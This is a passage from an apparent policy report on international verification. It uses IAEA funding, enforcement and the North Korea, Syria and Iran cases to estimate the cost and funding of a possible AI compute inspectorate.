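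The inspectorate for chemical weapons, which some researchers prefer to the IAEA as a model for AI, has had the same trouble. By late November 2026 its legal powers were unchanged, but it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the inspectorate's new head planned to pause operations in December and that work to destroy banned munitions in Syria might stop.

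Neither case proves that Washington wanted to influence a particular inspection, but it has openly used money to seek changes at the UN itself. The Trump administration demanded sweeping reforms in exchange for continued support (Amiri and Lee, 2026, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*). Carlson and Tilemann say the late payments to the IAEA amount to "bullying behaviour", whatever the motive.

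The penalty for not paying is weak. A member loses its vote only once it owes two years' dues, so a country that pays 25 percent of the budget can run up a debt of nearly €220 million before that happens. Carlson and Tilemann think the threat has prevented long defaults, but it doesn't deter a country from paying ten months late. The secretariat has proposed increasing the cash reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. That would cover one month, while the gap in 2026 was four and a half months.

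### Fewer visits

The IAEA has coped with more nuclear material and a flat budget partly by sending inspectors less often and relying more on seals, cameras and remote readings. In 2025 the agency also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua.

Remote monitoring could save substantial staff time. If inspectors visit a spent fuel store every three months, and each visit takes a little under five days of staff time, skipping three of the four visits would save about 14 days a year. At 100 stores the agency would save 1,400 days, a tenth of all its field time. The real saving would be smaller, because technicians have to maintain the equipment and somebody has to review the images.

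The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 contains €1.0 million for major safeguards investments, and the agency needs another €11.1 million from donors. It therefore relies on donations to buy some of the equipment that would let it manage with fewer inspectors.

The agency also saves resources by making fewer inspections in the states it trusts most. This frees inspectors for places where a state could obtain bomb material quickly, but it is safe only if the agency is right that the trusted states have no secret plants. Lyman's objection to relaxing checks on declared sites is strongest here, because if the agency misjudges a country, it will also have fewer inspectors there who might notice the mistake.

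### What an AI inspectorate might cost

No government has costed an AI inspectorate in detail, so any estimate depends heavily on what the agency is assumed to check. It might, for example, register chips, visit large data centres and repeat small parts of the biggest training runs.

If Epoch AI's growth trend holds, manufacturers will have sold about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Assume that the agency inspects sites with an average of 100,000 each. There would then be at most 500 of them, fewer than half the number of places under nuclear safeguards. If three inspectors visited every site four times a year, and each visit took five days including travel, the agency would need 30,000 days of fieldwork:

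500 sites × 4 visits × 3 inspectors × 5 days = 30,000 days

That is about twice what the IAEA does. A team of 300 inspectors could cover it if each spent 100 days a year in the field. Another 500 people might follow chip sales, analyse data, build equipment and run the organisation, bringing the total staff to 800.

Most of the inspectorate's staff would not have to be AI researchers. Auditors can compare serial numbers with a register, and electrical engineers can check a power meter. But the agency would also need perhaps 100 specialists in chip security and in training large models, and AI companies pay such people several times what an international civil servant earns. It could borrow some from national laboratories, but their careers would still depend on their governments. Paying 100 people market salaries would cost little compared with the damage that could result from missing a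 concealed training run.

| Annual cost | Assumption | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Most staff | 700 people at $200,000 each, with benefits | 140 |
| Specialists | 100 people at $1 million each | 100 |
| Monitoring equipment | $1 million per site, replaced every five years | 100 |
| Computers for repeating training | 5,000 H100-equivalents at $50,000 each, replaced every four years | 60 |
| Laboratories, travel, software and satellite images | A rough allowance | 100 |
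| Total | | 500 |

The price of the computers is the cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site divided by its capacity. In a year, 5,000 such chips could repeat 1 percent of each of about 20 runs of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

The number of sites matters most. If there were 2,000 sites, averaging only 25,000 H100-equivalents each, the same schedule would need 900 more inspectors and four times the monitoring equipment, and the total would approach $1 billion. It would rise further if the agency kept people permanently at the largest sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at each other's missile factories. Reliable counters built into chips, however, would eliminate many visits.

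The AI industry could easily fund an inspectorate, since even $1 billion would be less than 3 percent of what New Carlisle cost to build. It would be harder to collect the money in a way that no government or company under inspection could stop.

### Who could cut off the money

| Source | Who could starve the agency | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dues based on national income | The United States and China | Countries with few chips help pay to inspect those with many |
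| Dues based on computing power | The United States, possibly alone | The most inspected country pays most of the inspectors' wages |
| Fees from developers and data centre owners | A few large companies or their governments | Companies may expect a say in how the agency works |
| Levy on new chips | The governments where companies design and make the chips | The agency earns more when the industry grows |
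| Voluntary gifts | Any large donor | Donors choose the work |
| Endowment | Nobody, once governments have paid in | Governments pay a large sum before seeing results |

Dues based on computing power would charge countries roughly in proportion to the work they create, which looks fairest. But they would make the agency three times as dependent on the United States as the IAEA is, because about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance is there. The agency would run out of cash within months if Congress failed to pass a budget.

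Fees would shift the cost from taxpayers to the companies that profit from AI. The IAEA already recovers some costs under certain safeguards agreements, but expects to recover only €1.5 million in 2026, less than 1 percent of its verification budget. An AI agency would collect most of its fees from a few firms, because five American companies own 71 percent of the computing power. If one of them withheld payment during a dispute about an inspection, the agency would need that company's home government to enforce the debt. Charging fixed fees before the year begins, regardless of the number of visits, would at least remove the financial incentive to keep inspectors away.

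A levy on chips would only need to be very small. If about 30 million H100-equivalents are sold in a year, a levy of $17 on each, less than 0.1 percent of the price of a $25,000 chip, would raise about $500 million. Manufacturers could pay it when they register a chip, so the same record would show who owed money and which chips existed. Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could still stop the payments, and so could the United States through its power over the companies that design them. But either would have to order firms to break an agreed rule, which is more conspicuous than leaving a bill unpaid.

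Revenue from the levy would fall in a slump, although existing data centres would still need inspecting. A treaty that limited chip production would also reduce the inspectors' income, just when governments most wanted to know whether anyone was cheating. The levy's rate could rise automatically as sales fell, within limits fixed in the treaty.

An endowment would be the safest source of funding. At a return of 4 percent after inflation, $12.5 billion would provide $500 million a year indefinitely. The endowment would be about a third of the cost of New Carlisle, but governments that have frozen a budget of €442.1 million would be unlikely to pay it all at the start. A reserve covering one year's spending is more realistic, and doubling the levy for the first few years could build it up. The agency could then keep operating for twelve months during a dispute with its largest payer, whereas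 the larger reserve proposed for the IAEA would last one month.

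## Why the IAEA cannot punish a breach

With enough money and access, IAEA inspectors can discover that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, but the agency can do very little about it. In 1946 the United States proposed a much stronger international authority that would run the dangerous nuclear plants itself, with penalties that no government could veto.

### The Baruch Plan

The plan began as a report that two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, issued in March 1946. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, inspired much of it. The report argued that promises and inspections would never be enough while governments owned plants that could make bomb material, so an international authority should own the plants on behalf of all countries. This would also simplify inspection, because if only the authority could enrich uranium, inspectors who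 found anyone else's enrichment plant would not have to work out what it was for.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a UN commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech that Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and license and inspect the rest. It would also do all research on atomic explosives, so that it would know what to look for. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

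Baruch himself added the demand that the treaty fix penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. He insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He thought a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. Goldschmidt, who was a scientific adviser to the French delegation, recalls the negotiations in *A forerunner of the NPT?*. The veto was one of Moscow's conditions for joining the UN, and without it the Soviet Union and Poland faced a ten-to-two majority in the commission. The order of events also favoured Washington. The authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, so foreign staff would enter the Soviet Union long before the Americans gave up their bombs. Soviet leaders were relying on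 the secret locations of their factories and bases to protect them from atomic attack.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all existing ones within three months of ratification. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs, about half a dozen, with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

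In December the commission approved the principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan then needed the approval of the Security Council, where Moscow still had the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. A fairer offer might have failed too. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Gromyko was later certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Hatz reports that researchers have drawn the lesson for AI that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

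During the negotiations, Time's *The Inflexibles* pointed out another weakness in the plan, which was that a country willing to commit a major violation would probably also refuse its punishment. Without a veto to stop them, the other members could have voted to punish the Soviet Union, but they would still have had to enforce the penalty against one of the strongest armies in the world.

In June 1947 Gromyko made a second proposal, for an international commission whose inspectors would check accounts, measure stocks and investigate suspected violations. The commission could only recommend penalties to the Security Council. Goldschmidt helped draft the Western reply, which rejected the plan partly because it had "no provision for prompt and effective enforcement action". He later admitted that the same arguments would have ruled out the NPT. On enforcement, the IAEA is much closer to Gromyko's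 second proposal than to Baruch's plan.

### What governments settled for in 1957

By the time governments negotiated the IAEA's Statute, three countries had the bomb and many more wanted reactors. Bechhoefer and Stein, who both served as American advisers in the talks, describe them in *Atoms for Peace* (1957). The Soviet Union at first opposed any safeguards without a ban on atomic weapons, but gradually gave way. India objected more strongly, because the draft let the agency decide what happened to plutonium from a country's own reactors. Under a compromise, countries could keep as much plutonium as they could use for peaceful purposes, and the agency would hold the rest.

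The agency would own no dangerous plants, and could inspect a country only if that country had asked for safeguards or for help with a project. The Statute left serious penalties to the Security Council, which could act, Bechhoefer and Stein wrote, "assuming, of course, that the five permanent members agree".

Whether the IAEA could punish a breach hardly mattered at first. Fischer, one of the agency's first officials, recalls in the memoir *Looking back* that for several years it had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard. Its inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway.

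### From an inspector's report to a veto

Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a state's breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board decides whether the state has broken its agreement. If so, it calls on the state to correct the breach at once, and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

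Each of the Board's 35 members has one vote, and none has a veto. A finding needs a simple majority of those who vote for or against, so 17 votes were enough to find Syria in breach in 2011. Russia and China can therefore be outvoted. According to The Express Tribune (2026), this happened in September 2026, when the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to send its latest resolution on Iran to the Security Council.

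The Statute requires the Board to report a breach, but it sets no deadline and does not define how serious a failure has to be. Members who want to avoid a confrontation can argue that the evidence is incomplete or that the state deserves more time.

An IAEA report of a breach does not oblige the Security Council to act. Sanctions need nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. The General Assembly has no veto, but it can only recommend measures. Wasil (2024) concludes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that enforcement therefore often depends on what individual governments want, especially the most powerful ones.

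The veto would weaken enforcement more for AI than for nuclear weapons. The NPT lets all five countries with a veto keep nuclear weapons, so the Council never has to punish one of them for building a bomb. They use the veto to protect their allies. An AI agency that reported to the same Council would spend most of its time inspecting the United States and China, and either could veto its own punishment. Wasil gives the example of chemical weapons, which the United States accused Russia of using in Ukraine in 2024. The international inspectorate had opened no official investigation when he wrote.

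### The penalties the agency controls

If a state does not correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Board can suspend the agency's aid and direct other members to suspend theirs. It can also call for the return of nuclear material and equipment that the state received through the agency. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can suspend the membership rights of a state that has "persistently violated" its obligations, but only by a two-thirds majority. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat, in *IAEA safeguards sanctions*, find practically no other formal penalties.

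None of these penalties does a determined government much harm. The agency spends about €129 million a year on technical aid to some 150 countries, or less than €1 million each on average. Recalling material depends on the cooperation of the state that has it, as Bechhoefer and Stein noted in 1957. Most countries buy their reactors and fuel directly from other governments or companies, and a country that mines its own uranium and builds its own reactor has nothing to return. Suspending a country's membership rights removes its vote at the agency but does not prevent it from enriching uranium.

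The report may harm the state more than these penalties do. Fischer and colleagues point out that it alerts every government, and each can then stop nuclear trade with the state or impose sanctions. The United States and the European Union can do serious economic damage this way, but the IAEA has no say in whether they act.

### North Korea: thirteen years from finding to sanctions

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992, almost five years after the treaty's deadline. Nobody penalised it for the delay. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* gives the dates of the dispute that followed.

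Within months, samples contradicted North Korea's claim that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General, explained the evidence in a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993). Reprocessing produces plutonium and waste from the same fuel, so their isotopes should correspond. Blix said the plutonium and waste that North Korea had declared were "like two gloves which don't match", which meant there was more of both somewhere. He could not say whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing.

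The waste was the better thing to look for, because it is much harder to hide. Producing a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of it, so a significant quantity of 8 kg would leave about 1,600 cubic metres. The agency wanted samples from two places at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. Officials had already visited one, a building that their hosts said had a single storey. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed another storey underneath, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other, North Korea had buried what looked like a waste store, removed the road and planted trees.

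Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he hoped would be easier for North Korea to accept. On 9 February 1993 he formally requested a special inspection. North Korea replied that both sites were military, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

In May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining, but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June and let inspectors maintain their cameras and seals, but not do the rest of their work. A year later it hastily unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how much plutonium the reactor had made. On 10 June 1994 the Board cut off all aid except medical projects, and three days later North Korea left the IAEA.

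The United States was seeking UN sanctions against North Korea, which said it would treat them as a declaration of war. Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang and opened the way to a deal. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant, and inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised to arrange two power reactors and to supply fuel oil until they were ready.

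North Korea had broken its agreement and was then offered reactors, which set a bad precedent. But the deal restrained it more than any Security Council resolution had. The frozen reactor could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year, so keeping it idle for eight years prevented about 48 kg, or six significant quantities. The IAEA never managed to check North Korea's original declaration, even after 17 rounds of technical talks.

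The deal collapsed after October 2002, when the United States said that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. Washington and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and in December North Korea cut the seals and expelled the inspectors. It declared that it had left the NPT as of 11 January 2003, and it extracted the plutonium from the fuel it had unloaded in 1994. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February, and in April the Council expressed "concern".

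North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council imposed its first sanctions on the nuclear programme. It had imposed none in the thirteen and a half years since the Board's finding, when North Korea had not yet tested a weapon and sanctions might still have prevented it from doing so.

After further tests, the Council banned most North Korean exports, including coal, and limited the country's oil imports. The sanctions made North Korea poorer, but it kept its weapons and has tested six of them. A UN panel of experts spent fifteen years documenting how North Korea evaded the sanctions, for example by moving oil between ships at sea. By 2024 Russia was using North Korean ammunition in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions it had voted for. On 28 March that year Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, and the panel shut down a month later.

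The sanctions remain in force because they have no expiry date, and any permanent member can veto a resolution to lift them. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since April 2009 and watches Yongbyon mainly through satellite images.

### Syria: a finding and no response

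In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert of eastern Syria. The following April the United States told the IAEA that it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. By then Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building. On their only visit to the site, in June 2008, inspectors found uranium particles that did not match any material Syria had declared. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli bombs, which the agency considered unlikely. Syria refused further access.

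After three years of requests, the agency concluded in May 2011 that the building had very probably been a reactor. In June the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. The Security Council discussed the report behind closed doors in July but took no action, not even ordering Syria to let inspectors back in. The case for urgency was weak, since the reactor was gone and Syria was sliding into civil war. In 2025, after Bashar al-Assad had fallen, Syria's new government agreed to admit inspectors to the suspect sites.

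The organisation that inspects for chemical weapons had little more success with the Syrian government. Wasil describes how it suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, while Russia, which supported Syria, blocked tougher measures in the Security Council.

### Breaches settled without sanctions

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain. It had bought centrifuges and a bomb design from A.Q. Khan's smuggling network. In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance, but praised its cooperation and reported the case to the Security Council for information only. The Council imposed no penalty, and the United States soon lifted most of its sanctions, which dated from earlier disputes, mainly over terrorism. Washington had been able to offer sanctions relief, an incentive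 the IAEA did not have.

South Korea avoided even a finding of non-compliance. In August 2004 it told the agency that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77 percent, and had separated a little plutonium in 1982. The Board expressed serious concern but took no further action. This was reasonable, since the amounts were tiny and the government cooperated. But because South Korea is an American ally and the Board is free to decide what counts as non-compliance, less favoured states had a reason to complain of double standards.

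### How long it took

The Board has found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Iraq was already under sanctions for invading Kuwait, and Romania's new government had itself reported its predecessor's breach. The other four cases show how long the procedure can take.

| State | First evidence | Board's finding | First UN sanctions over the nuclear programme | Evidence to finding | Finding to sanctions |
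|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Summer 1992 | April 1993 | October 2006 | About 9 months | 13½ years |
| Iran | August 2002 | September 2005 | December 2006 | About 3 years | 15 months |
| Libya | December 2003 | March 2004 | None | Under 3 months | – |
| Syria | April 2008 | June 2011 | None | About 3 years | – |

Baruch wanted a system that could respond within the twelve months a violator might need to build a bomb. Iran's case moved the fastest from evidence to sanctions, and it took four years and four months. A company with 100,000 AI chips could complete seventeen 90-day training runs in that time. Governments sometimes used the delay to negotiate, and with Libya they did not need sanctions, but a violator can also use the delay to finish the prohibited work.

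### Should inspectors also punish?

Defenders of the IAEA's design compare the agency to a fire alarm because it warns governments, which are responsible for responding. The idea predates the agency and appears in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed no penalties on the grounds that a government's seizure of an international plant would give other countries enough warning to act.

The agency has a mixed record of detecting breaches. It exposed North Korea's false declaration within a year of starting inspections. It missed secret sites in several other countries, although Baker found that the weapons programmes involved were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. A war stopped Iraq's programme, an air strike stopped Syria's and a negotiated deal ended Libya's. North Korea is the only one of the six states that built a weapon, and governments had thirteen years'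 warning before its first test.

The better argument for separating inspection from punishment is that governments are more willing to admit inspectors who can only report. Stalin's government rejected an authority backed by penalties, and a year later offered to accept inspectors whose recommendations it could veto. This is modest evidence, since the offer required the United States to disarm first, and Goldschmidt suspected that Moscow expected the United States to refuse. The negotiations over the Statute are somewhat better evidence. Governments gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" connected with agency projects, and Bechhoefer and Stein were struck by how little controversy this caused. Governments would surely have objected more if the inspectors could also have imposed sanctions.

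Separating findings from penalties probably also helps inspectors report honestly. If every finding automatically led to economic sanctions, the accused state and its allies would put far more pressure on inspectors to soften their reports. The Board took about three years each to reach findings on Iran and Syria, even though neither finding carried an automatic penalty.

Separating inspection from punishment helps persuade states to sign an agreement, but it does much less to persuade a violator to admit inspectors, because a government with something to hide also fears what other countries will do with the inspectors' report. North Korea shut out inspectors who had no power to punish it. In Iraq after 1991, inspectors saw more than they had anywhere before, while the Security Council kept sanctions in place until Iraq disarmed. Iraq accepted these terms after losing a war, and few governments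 would accept them voluntarily, but the threat of punishment did not keep inspectors out.

Inspectors should therefore stay out of punishment, but governments can decide how to respond before a breach occurs. Blix told the Security Council in 1993 that when a state resists inspection, "the backing of the Security Council is required". The Council could give that backing in advance, through a standing resolution that obliges any state in non-compliance to accept wider inspections. A permanent member might agree to this more readily before it knew which of its allies it would affect. Such a rule would have helped in Syria, where the Council never ordered the government to cooperate. But North Korea would probably have refused the wider inspections too, and the Council would have faced the same decision about sanctions that it avoided in 1993.

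## Iran from 2002 to 2026

Iran's nuclear programme has tested every part of the non-proliferation regime, from uranium accounting to the Security Council's veto. For ten years governments could also restore UN sanctions on Iran without facing a veto, which the regime does not normally allow. By December 2026 inspectors had access to only one Iranian site, a power station, and could not say where Iran kept enriched uranium sufficient for about ten bombs.

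### The secret plant at Natanz

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which some reactors need. Iran had been in the NPT since 1970, and its safeguards agreement had been in force since 1974. Building Natanz in secret did not in itself break the agreement, because the rule Iran then followed normally required a state to send the IAEA a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter version, called modified Code 3.1, which requires a design as soon as the government decides to build.

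Inspectors discovered the breaches once they began asking questions. Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, and had used some of it to test centrifuges. Swipe samples from a workshop in Tehran contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts, and later evidence largely supported this.

Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran in late 2003 to suspend enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol. While those talks continued, the Board of Governors did not find Iran in non-compliance, although it already had a list of Iran's breaches. Langenbach writes in a brief for NTI that the Europeans demanded "objective guarantees" that the programme was peaceful, while Iran cited its right to nuclear energy under Article IV of the NPT. In August 2005 Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges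 use.

On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Its resolution, published by the IAEA, cited "many failures and breaches" and a "history of concealment". Kerr reports in *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* that the vote was 22 to 1, with Russia and China among the 12 members that abstained, and that the resolution set no date for reporting Iran to the Security Council. The Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, this time with Russia and China voting in favour. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol that month, so inspectors lost their wider access as the dispute became more serious.

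The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in July 2006 and imposed its first sanctions in December. By June 2010 it had passed three more rounds, which restricted trade in nuclear, missile and military goods and froze assets. Russia and China voted for all of them. But Iran kept adding centrifuges, going from a few hundred when the sanctions began to about 19,000 by 2013. One of its new plants, Fordow, was inside a mountain, and Western intelligence services discovered it before Iran declared it in 2009.

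From 2012 the United States and the European Union went much further than the UN required and cut off most of Iran's oil sales and banking. These measures did far more economic damage than the UN sanctions, and Iran began serious negotiations in 2013.

### The 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the EU. Iran accepted limits on its programme, and the other parties lifted most nuclear sanctions.

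For 15 years Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, enriched to at most 3.67 percent. That amount contains about 203 kg of uranium, so:

203 kg × 3.67% ≈ 7.4 kg of uranium-235

This is a tenth of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. Iran also removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges. The aim was to lengthen the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb once it decided to. American officials estimated that it rose from two or three months to about a year.

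Inspectors gained more access than the Additional Protocol gives them anywhere else, including the right to monitor centrifuge-part workshops for 20 years and uranium ore mills for 25. A secret enrichment plant would therefore also have required a secret source of uranium and a secret centrifuge factory.

The deal also set a time limit for resolving disputes over access. If Iran and the agency could not agree within 14 days on a visit to a suspicious site, a commission of the eight parties had 7 days to decide, and Iran then had 3 days to comply. Five votes were enough, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a visit even together. Critics correctly objected that 24 days was long enough to clear out a small laboratory, although swipe samples might still have revealed the work done there.

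### How snapback got around the veto

Western governments feared that once the UN lifted its sanctions, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. Resolution 2231, which the Security Council passed unanimously on 20 July 2015, solved this problem by changing what the Council would vote on. Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025) explains the procedure:

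1. A party to the deal notifies the Council of another party's "significant non-performance".
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, all the old sanctions return.

A permanent member can normally use its veto to block sanctions. Under this procedure, it could veto only the continuation of sanctions relief, and doing so would bring the sanctions back. By agreeing to the procedure in advance, Russia and China gave up the power to protect Iran with a veto.

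The snapback clause had weaknesses too. The complaining government judged for itself whether a breach was significant, without needing a finding from the IAEA. Snapback could only restore all the UN sanctions at once, which made it too drastic for a minor breach. The clause was also due to expire in October 2025.

### The American exit and the loss of monitoring

On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. He objected that the restrictions would expire and did not cover missiles. The United States restored its own sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, so Iran lost most of its economic gains even though the other parties stayed in the deal.

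Snapback was no use to Iran because it would only have restored sanctions on Iran. Iran's practical remedy was to stop meeting its commitments, which it began to do in 2019.

In August 2020, the United States announced that it was triggering snapback, a clause from the deal it had left. Some UN restrictions on Iran's arms trade were due to expire that October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). In a document circulated by the United Nations (2020), the United States argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and so gave it "a fixed right" to trigger snapback, whatever it had done since. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members disagreed, and the attempt failed.

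In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1, and shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops. In April it began enriching uranium to 60 percent. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report from the IAEA to its Board, notes that no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has enriched uranium to that level. In every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 993 are unwanted uranium-238. Enriching to 60 percent removes about 988 of them, and reaching 90 percent means removing only about 4 more.

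### The finding and the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time, by 19 votes to 3. It based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material.

That day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and other targets that morning. On 22 June the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The fighting ended on 24 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

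The agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025:

| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 kg | 37 kg |
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg | 265 kg |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 kg | – |

The uranium enriched to 60 percent is the most worrying part. At 25 kg of uranium-235 to a significant quantity, this stock amounts to

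440.9 kg × 60% ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

By the day the bombing began, inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the stock. The other 8 kg, less than 2 percent, was an estimate based partly on the plants' operating records. Inspectors have verified none of the stock since, although the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, which made it much harder for Iran to enrich the stock further. But uranium hexafluoride is stored in portable cylinders, and Iran may have moved some of them before the strikes, so the damage to the plants does not establish what happened to the stock. Most of the 60 percent material is probably in tunnels at Isfahan, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026).

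### Snapback in 2025

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause was due to expire. On 19 September, a draft Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. It needed nine votes to pass, so the Western powers did not have to use their vetoes. The old sanctions returned on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

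Some governments said that snapback was invalid. A letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) argued that the process had to start with the deal's own dispute procedure. The three European governments replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020, as another United Nations (2025) document records. Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but it could not make governments enforce the sanctions, which Russia and China still refuse to recognise.

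Snapback did not bring inspectors back either. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections at all declared sites, including the bombed ones. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025), but Iran had not sent the required report on the damaged sites. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding that Iran comply "fully and without qualification", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

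The Board was entitled to make the demand, but it gained nothing and lost an agreement that was partly working. If the Board had been more patient, inspectors might have stayed at the undamaged sites for longer. They probably would never have reached the uranium, since Iran had given no sign in ten weeks that it would allow this.

### War and a return to one power station

In February 2026 Grossi advised on verification at two rounds of talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva. Two days after the second round, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. All inspections stopped. For three months the agency followed events mainly through commercial satellite images and messages from Iran. The images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr.

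Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June and again on 12–15 September. It is the easiest Iranian site to inspect and one of the least worrying, because its reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026) reports that on 10 June the Board demanded a full account of the enriched uranium. Iran did not provide one.

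In mid-June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to halt the war and open 60 days of nuclear talks. The memorandum soon collapsed, and accounts differ on whether the war is over. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says the memorandum ended the war, while The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters story from 19 November, refers to a war in its ninth month.

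### The second report to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such report in 20 years, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). The vote came 15 months after the Board found Iran in non-compliance, compared with less than five months for the earlier report. One Board member could not vote because it had not paid its dues (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

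| Date | Board decision | For | Against | Abstained | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
| February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | For |
| June 2025 | Non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |
| November 2025 | Demand for full cooperation | 19 | 3 | 12 | Against |
| June 2026 | Demand for an account of the uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 | Against |
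| September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

In 2006 Russia and China voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council over undeclared experiments and imports. Twenty years later they voted against reporting it, when more than ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium were unaccounted for. The gap in Iran's accounts was far more serious in 2026, though Iran also had a better excuse for it. The two governments' relations with Washington and Tehran explain the change in their votes better than the evidence does.

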